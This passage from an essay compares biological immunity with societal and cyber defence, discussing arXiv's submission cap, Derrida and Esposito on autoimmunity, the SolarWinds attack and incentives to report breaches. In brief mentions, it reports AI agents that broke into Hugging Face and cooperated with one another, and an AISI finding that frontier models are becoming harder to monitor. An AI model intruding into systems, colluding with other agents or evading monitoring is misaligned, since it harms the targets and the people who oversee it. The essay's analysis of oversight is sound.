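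Submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling had taken about eight years. The September papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough. Gault (2026) reports that it objects to a flood of thin papers, dense AI-written papers, and single studies split into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

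arXiv had tried narrower measures before limiting everyone, a step that looks heavy-handed if a small group causes the trouble. In late 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and opinion papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. A numerical limit also has an advantage over these rules and over AI detectors, because nobody has to decide whether a machine wrote a paper. Nobody can be falsely accused under it, though it can hold back honest people who have more than two good papers.

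Avasthi (2026) complains that even rejected papers count towards the limit, and that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, whatever the pace of research. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit. It will therefore restrict people who work alone more than members of large teams.

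Submissions to arXiv kept growing despite the limit. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with the monthly growth of about 3% that would double submissions in two years. This doesn't prove the limit failed, because the total might have been higher without it, and about 21,000 people could have submitted all of October's papers within the rule, at two each. The total also doesn't measure whether the limit saved moderators' time, which was arXiv's main aim.

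### Derrida and the self-harming state

Governments can also damage what they are defending. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida called this "autoimmunity" in an interview in New York a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The interview was published in *Philosophy in a Time of Terror* (2003).

Derrida's meaning differs a little from the medical one. He had in mind a living thing that destroys its own protection rather than its healthy tissue, as when a state weakens the laws and freedoms that make it safe to live in. He saw this happening both before and after the attacks. The hijackers had trained at American flight schools, and the United States had supported Islamist fighters in Afghanistan during the Cold War. Afterwards, the fear of something worse to come kept the trauma alive, and a violent response could produce more of the enemies it was supposed to eliminate.

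In *Rogues*, also from 2003, he added that the American government was restricting freedoms at home in the name of defending democracy. His other main example was Algeria, where the authorities cancelled an election in January 1992 because an Islamist party was about to win it, on the grounds that the party would have abolished democracy.

Derrida didn't think a democracy could be cured of the tendency to harm itself in its own defence. It has to let people criticise its rules and elect its opponents, and the same openness lets it correct its mistakes. A state that gave up this openness to keep its enemies out would no longer be a democracy.

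Derrida's idea of autoimmunity is a useful warning about defences that work by removing freedoms. It helps much less in deciding how far a particular law should go, because he gives no measure of how much surveillance or policing is too much. Calling a law autoimmune also assumes that people agree on which freedoms are the healthy parts of the state, but they often disagree.

### Telling overreaction from justified caution

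Defenders of a strict measure can reasonably reply that a charge of overreaction depends on a judgement about how much harm the threat would have done. If the measure works, nobody sees the harm it prevented. This makes it hard to judge the cancellation of Algeria's election, which led to a civil war that killed perhaps 100,000 people or more. Nobody can observe what the winners would have done in office.

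Failing to act also harms people. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people. If Cloudflare had waited a month to protect its customers from the React flaw, some would probably have lost data. People harmed by a measure, such as a falsely accused student, can often identify it as the cause, but the people it saves may never know they were in danger.

Even a good threshold can produce many false alarms, so one unnecessary response doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. The record over many responses is more informative. Suppose a bank says that at least one in 100 of the accounts it freezes belongs to a thief. If it reviews 300 frozen accounts and finds no thieves, either the bank has been unlucky or its estimate is too high. If the estimate were right, the chance of finding none would be at most 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. This test needs accurate reviews, and it can mislead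 if the freezes scare thieves away. It also can't check a claim that one DNA order in a billion comes from an attacker, because that would take about three billion orders.

Evidence about how well a defence works can sometimes settle whether it is worth the harm it does, even when people disagree about the threat. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, examined the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. Someone who fully accepted the government's view of terrorism could still conclude that the programme gave up privacy for very little.

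Comparing outcomes with and without a defence gives even better evidence. A university could use an AI detector in half its courses, chosen at random, and compare cheating, appeals and students' marks with those in the other half. It could also compare the detector with a less harmful measure, such as asking students for drafts. If drafts deter as much cheating, the detector's false accusations are hard to justify, however common cheating is.

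arXiv could test its limit in a similar way. It could report how long moderators spend on each paper, how long good papers wait, and how many submissions it rejects, before and after October. It could also count the papers that people with a good record had to hold back. If waiting times fell sharply and few of those people reached the limit, the caution would look justified. If waiting times stayed the same while careful researchers waited months to post their work, a limit only on people whose papers moderators often reject would be a better choice.

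## How a society differs from a body

A university can try a defence, measure the harm it does and drop it. Immune systems also improved by trial and error, but over hundreds of millions of years. They faced opponents that couldn't plan, and they protected bodies with fairly clear boundaries, whose cells had little to gain from working against one another. A society has none of these advantages, and missing any one of them might make the analogy fail.

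### Attackers that plan

In August 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked an internet mailing list whether anyone had studied Drexler's active shields as a defence against hostile nanotechnology. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, replied that immune systems do fairly well against natural replicators, but that they use a lot of energy and that animals have evolved sex, with all its complications, to improve their chances. He concluded that shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

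In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) agreed that biology gave some hope, but asked what would happen "if the parasites were designed instead of evolved". ("Goo" was the mailing list's word for runaway self-copying machines.) He suggested in reply that the defence would be designed too, which might cancel out the attacker's advantage.

In computer security, attackers and defenders have both been designing for decades, and their advantages haven't cancelled out. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, point out that attackers can test many methods in private and launch only the best. A microbe succeeds or fails only in real hosts, and each failure gives an immune system something to learn from.

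Suppose a defence stops 98% of new attacks, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who experiments where the defenders can see will fail 49 times on average before succeeding, which gives the defenders 49 samples to study. But an attacker with a copy of the defence can test attacks privately. After 150 private attempts, the attacker has about a 95% chance of having found one that works, and the defenders have no samples.

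The SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, involved this kind of preparation. Intruders, whom Schrom and colleagues describe as Russian operatives, broke into SolarWinds, the maker of a network management program called Orion. While the company was building an update, the intruders swapped in their own code, let the company's tools package it, and then restored the original. Customers installed the update because they trusted the supplier. The hidden code stayed inactive for two weeks before contacting the intruders for instructions, and it used a modified version of a security testing tool.

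Several of these steps have parallels in biology. Many infections lie dormant, for example, and tuberculosis hides inside macrophages. But Schrom and colleagues think a series of mutations could hardly have produced the whole operation. The early steps gained the attackers almost nothing until the later ones worked, and natural selection can't favor a mutation for benefits that come only later.

Planners also aren't bound by a limit that evolution places on many germs. A pathogen that kills its host too quickly has less chance to spread, so selection often favours moderate harm, although Ebola and rabies are exceptions. Someone who builds a virus to kill people doesn't need it to persist.

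Sandberg replied to Bostrom that a defence is vulnerable if the enemy knows how it works, so people should design and evolve their defences so that each one is unique. Some songbirds protect themselves from cuckoos by laying eggs with markings particular to each female, so a cuckoo would have to copy a pattern it hasn't seen. Most operating systems place parts of a program at random addresses in memory, which defeats many attacks that rely on knowing an exact address. Attackers also gain less from testing an attack privately when their copy of a system differs from the target's. But manufacturers and buyers like standard products, and a few operating systems and chip designs run nearly all the world's computers.

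Unlike germs, attackers who plan can also be deterred by the threat of punishment. Sandberg noted that an attack with explosives would alarm the victim's friends and neighbours, and the attacker would have to deal with them as well. But deterrence requires knowing who attacked, and Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had broken in until a week after stopping them. Deterrence also works on an AI agent mainly through the people who run it, and those people may find their agents harder to supervise. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

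Bostrom's reply is therefore only partly right. Designers can make larger leaps than evolution can, and Sandberg, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, proposed combining occasional redesign with an evolutionary search for improvements. But defenders can rarely start afresh, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works once. Schrom and colleagues observe that new software usually has to work with old software, so engineers tinker with what they have, much as evolution does.

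### Only one civilisation

Immune systems are good partly because so many animals with slightly worse ones died. Nautilus' *Mother Nature's 7 Lessons for a Safer World* (2023) puts the evolution of the flatworm's immune system at nearly 840 million years. A species can survive heavy losses while its immune system evolves. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, the virus killed more than 99% of those it infected, but the survivors bred and later generations were more resistant.

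Some species don't recover from disease. *The Cyber Immune System* (Tallam, 2025) mentions a fungus that has devastated amphibians around the world. The success of immune systems in living animals gives limited reason for confidence, because every animal alive today comes from a line that survived, and the lines that died out aren't around to study.

Suppose a defence has a one in 200 chance each year of failing completely. If 1,000 separate animal populations rely on it, about 606 of them will still exist after a century. A single civilisation with the same defence has a 39% chance of being destroyed over the same period. To reduce that to 1%, it would need a defence that fails about 50 times less often, with an annual risk of one in 10,000. Evolution did not select for that much reliability, because surviving populations could spread into the territory of those that died out.

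The 1997 discussion reached the same problem a week after it began. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Yudkowsky (1997) insisted that a shield must be invulnerable to hostile replicators, because a city that they reduce to radioactive ash has lost, however sophisticated its defences. He argued that an attacker who can always destroy one cell of a defence can eventually destroy them all, unless the defence grows faster than the attacker destroys it. Sandberg wanted only a sufficiently strong shield, because he thought the defenders would still win if they removed the threat by losing a limited number of cells.

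Which view is right depends on how far a threat can spread. Banks can absorb the first losses from a new fraud, but humanity has no such margin against a pathogen that could reach everyone. Yudkowsky's fallback, which nobody can carry out today, was to move everyone into separate space colonies before releasing nanotechnology. This would in effect give humanity several bodies instead of one.

On a smaller scale, people already sacrifice a part to save the whole. Network operators disconnect infected computers, and farmers near a foot-and-mouth outbreak may kill healthy animals. A government could cut off one region's network or let one company fail. But people aren't expendable in the way cells are. Schrom and colleagues write that authorities used to execute people who escaped from quarantined ships, and that early quarantine stations were in practice a way of culling the people inside.

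The strongest reply is that the body also learns without dying. In clonal selection, cells compete and most lose, but the animal survives. Schrom and colleagues note that this process partly makes up for microbes evolving much faster than their hosts. Defenders can do something similar by testing thousands of candidate monitors against simulated attacks and keeping the best. Tallam compares red-team exercises to the way natural selection improves immunity. This answers much of the objection, but only for attacks that people can rehearse.

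Another difference is that evolution favours defences that help an animal reproduce, and does not directly select for its comfort or its health afterwards. Schrom and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why immune systems malfunction in old age. A society that chose its defences the same way would neglect many of the people it most wants to protect.

### Why a cell reports its own infection

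A cell infected by a virus displays fragments of viral protein on its surface, which lead killer T cells to destroy it. Evolution can favour this display, even though it gets the cell killed, because nearly all of a body's cells carry the same genes. Those genes reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm, so a skin cell would gain nothing by not displaying its infection if the body then died.

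A company, by contrast, can gain by hiding a breach. The reluctance to share information around the Hugging Face intrusion is to be expected in a system whose members can survive or fail independently.

The body's second safeguard, which regulators could copy, is to treat a missing signal as a warning. Some viruses stop infected cells from displaying viral fragments, but natural killer cells, a type of innate immune cell, attack cells that carry too few of the molecules that hold such fragments. Similarly, a regulator could inspect a company that reports no incidents when similar companies report dozens, and a monitor could raise an alarm when there is a gap in an AI agent's records.

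A society also has trouble getting everyone to pay for defence. The whole body feeds its immune system, and no organ can opt out. Schrom and colleagues call cybersecurity and public health impure public goods, meaning that people benefit from both their own defences and everyone else's, so they are tempted to let others pay. Suppose a monitor costs a company $100,000 a year, saves it $60,000 in losses and saves outsiders $200,000. The monitor is worth buying for society, but the company would lose $40,000 a year by buying it. If the law made the company pay for a quarter of the harm to outsiders, the monitor would save the company $110,000 a year, enough to justify buying it.

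Companies may also stop paying for security when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Schrom and colleagues say Equifax, a credit-reporting company, invested significantly in security only after a 2017 breach exposed the information of 147 million people.

*Principles of Security* (Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2013), written in 2008 for a US Navy strategy group, attributes much of the internet's insecurity to this lack of common defence. Each owner protects a single machine, and subscribing to a security service is optional. Malicious software can copy itself across the network, but information about how to stop it cannot spread in the same way. Attackers can therefore take over the weakest computers and use them against the rest.

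Checks on AI developers also depend partly on consent. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards, not to mandate requirements. Cooperation may get technical work started sooner than a law would, but developers with a lot to hide have a strong reason not to take part.

Copies of one AI model share their internal settings much as a body's cells share genes, so in that respect they resemble a body more than citizens do. But their common interest, if they have one, may not match society's. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated well with one another.

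A defender of the analogy can answer that bodies have internal conflicts too. Cancer begins when cells multiply in ways that harm the body. Sandberg described immune cells as killers that are "just barely tamed", which the body keeps in check by removing those that would attack it. Cooperation in a body depends on enforcement as well as shared genes, and societies also enforce cooperation, through means such as taxes, liability and insurance.

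Some defences serve both private and public interests, so they need much less enforcement. Schrom and colleagues give the example of insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect the sleeper, keep an infected sleeper from passing malaria to mosquitoes, and kill mosquitoes that would have bitten someone else. Automatic software updates similarly protect a computer's owner and make the computer harder to use in attacks on others. According to Nautilus, a country worried about invasive species may get more for its money by improving inspections at a foreign port than at home.

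### Immunity was a legal idea first

A body has a rough natural boundary, but a society has to decide who belongs to it. The word "immunity" has been tied to this political question from the beginning. *Immunity and Freedom* (Long and Willis, 2026) traces the word to Roman law, where it meant an exemption from particular duties. In medieval Europe it described the Church's freedom from civil control. Scientists borrowed the term in the late nineteenth century to describe exemption from illness.

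Cohen (2009) argues in *A Body Worth Defending* that biomedicine took the ideas of both immunity and self-defence from politics. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes had called self-defence the first natural right during the English Civil War. Cohen says biomedicine combined the two ideas in the 1880s and 1890s into the picture of a body that defends itself against invaders.

In Scientific American's *A Cure for COVID-19 Will Take More Than Personal Immunity*, Cohen credits the idea of immunity as defence to the zoologist Elie Metchnikoff. Cholera had reached Europe along colonial trade routes, and people described the epidemics as invasions. From 1851, diplomats, lawyers, doctors and military leaders met at international conferences to agree on quarantines. Metchnikoff combined this military imagery with legal language and called immunity "host defence". Cohen objects that this shifted medicine's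 focus from the community to the individual, although a person's chance of recovery also depends on food, shelter and care.

This history weakens one use of the analogy. Someone who says a nation must repel foreigners because bodies repel germs is taking an old political idea, which medicine borrowed, and presenting it as a lesson from nature. Biology doesn't determine who counts as a foreigner in a society. The history doesn't show that immunology is wrong, however. Cohen quotes the physicist Lee Smolin, who says that whether a theory is true is a separate question from what its central metaphor implies.

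### Protection that negates what it protects

The Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito (2013), in *Community, Immunity, Biopolitics*, traces both "community" and "immunity" to the Latin *munus*, a gift or duty that people owe one another. Members of a community share this duty, and someone who is immune is exempt from it. In this older sense, a developer that escapes the safety checks its competitors undergo is immune, and its exemption weakens the common defence.

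Esposito's main claim is that immunity is necessary for life but destroys what it protects if it goes too far. This is close to Derrida's idea of autoimmunity, but Esposito emphasizes the loss of openness to other people more. A society may survive behind its barriers but lose the freedom that made survival worthwhile. His most extreme example is Nazi Germany, which made racial defence the centre of its politics and ordered its own destruction when defeat seemed certain.

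Bostrom described a peaceful version in the 1997 discussion. People realise that, if everyone remains free to use advanced nanotechnology, someone will design a doomsday virus. They protect themselves from it by transferring their minds to a computer and giving up the physical world, where only a robot can still act.

Esposito (2014) argues in *Immunization and Violence* that protection can grow without limit because a society may adjust its sense of the risk to match its demand for protection, instead of matching its defences to the risk. He thinks this has happened with immigration, which he says people are completely wrong to see as a major danger to their societies.

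Esposito's claim is plausible but hard to accept as a general rule, and he offers no measurements to support it. Equifax had the opposite problem, spending too little on a real danger. A society can be overprotected against foreigners while being underprotected against data theft. One way to check for either problem is to see whether spending on a defence rises and falls with the losses it is meant to prevent. Esposito himself says that no individual or society can do without defences.

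### Judging conduct instead of membership

A society can avoid part of this problem by looking for harmful conduct instead of foreigners. Stacey and Bar-Yam propose limiting the right to send data across the internet, as far as possible, to those who don't damage it. Like danger theory, their proposal tests for harm, so people would keep access if they used the network peacefully and lose it if they attacked, whatever their citizenship.

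Conduct is often a better test than country of origin, even if security is the only concern. Suppose a company receives a million orders for DNA, ten of them malicious. One country places 5% of the orders but 10% of the malicious ones, so its orders are twice as risky as average. If the company refuses every order from that country, it stops one malicious order, misses nine, and turns away 49,999 legitimate ones. Screening every order for dangerous sequences would treat all customers alike and could catch malicious orders from anywhere.

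Membership is a particularly poor guide to threats when attackers work through insiders. The malicious SolarWinds code came from a trusted supplier, and a misbehaving AI agent has the access its owner gave it. Schrom and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in the 2016 US election, when Russian hackers amplified posts by people with minority political opinions to make those opinions seem more common. Filtering out the opinions as foreign would have silenced the people who wrote the posts, whereas a rule against networks of fake accounts would have targeted the deception without restricting opinions.

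Deciding what counts as damage is still political. A strike damages an employer, and a leaked document damages a government, but many people would want to protect strikes and leaks. Stacey and Bar-Yam would also have internet routers enforce their rule, so whoever defined damage could silence people very quickly. A rule about conduct at least applies to everyone, and an accused person can dispute the evidence or stop the conduct, whereas someone accused of being foreign can't disprove the charge by behaving well.

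Rules about conduct can take effect too late, as damage signals can, so some membership lists are still necessary. A hospital, for example, needs a list of the people who may open patients' records. These lists work because someone has the authority to draw them up, and because a person left off loses access to one system rather than a place in society.

### Which mechanisms survive

The immune mechanisms that carry over best to a society work within a single body during its lifetime and sacrifice only things that people can replace. Mechanisms that rely on shared genes need a legal or financial substitute, and those that rely on the deaths of many bodies have no acceptable counterpart for a civilisation.

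| Immune mechanism | Does it survive? | What a society has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Yes | Vary and test them, because attackers study them |
| Fast local containment | Yes | Make it reversible, because it may stop honest people |
| Differences between hosts | Yes | Pay for variety that buyers and manufacturers wouldn't choose |
| Selection among detectors | Yes | Use simulated attacks, so that only programs fail |
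| Vaccination | Yes, for attacks that people can rehearse | Find other safeguards for the rest |
| Memory | Partly | Store what attacks have in common, because planners can test their methods against known signatures |
| Displaying signs of infection | Only with incentives | Protect those who report, and investigate silence |
| Restraint of immune cells | Yes, through law | Give people appeals and limit the defenders' powers |
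| Telling self from nonself | Only in small systems with an agreed list | Judge conduct and harm everywhere else |
| Killing infected cells | For machines and accounts, sometimes for firms | Never treat people as expendable cells |
| Improvement through the deaths of hosts | No | Prevent failures that could reach everyone |
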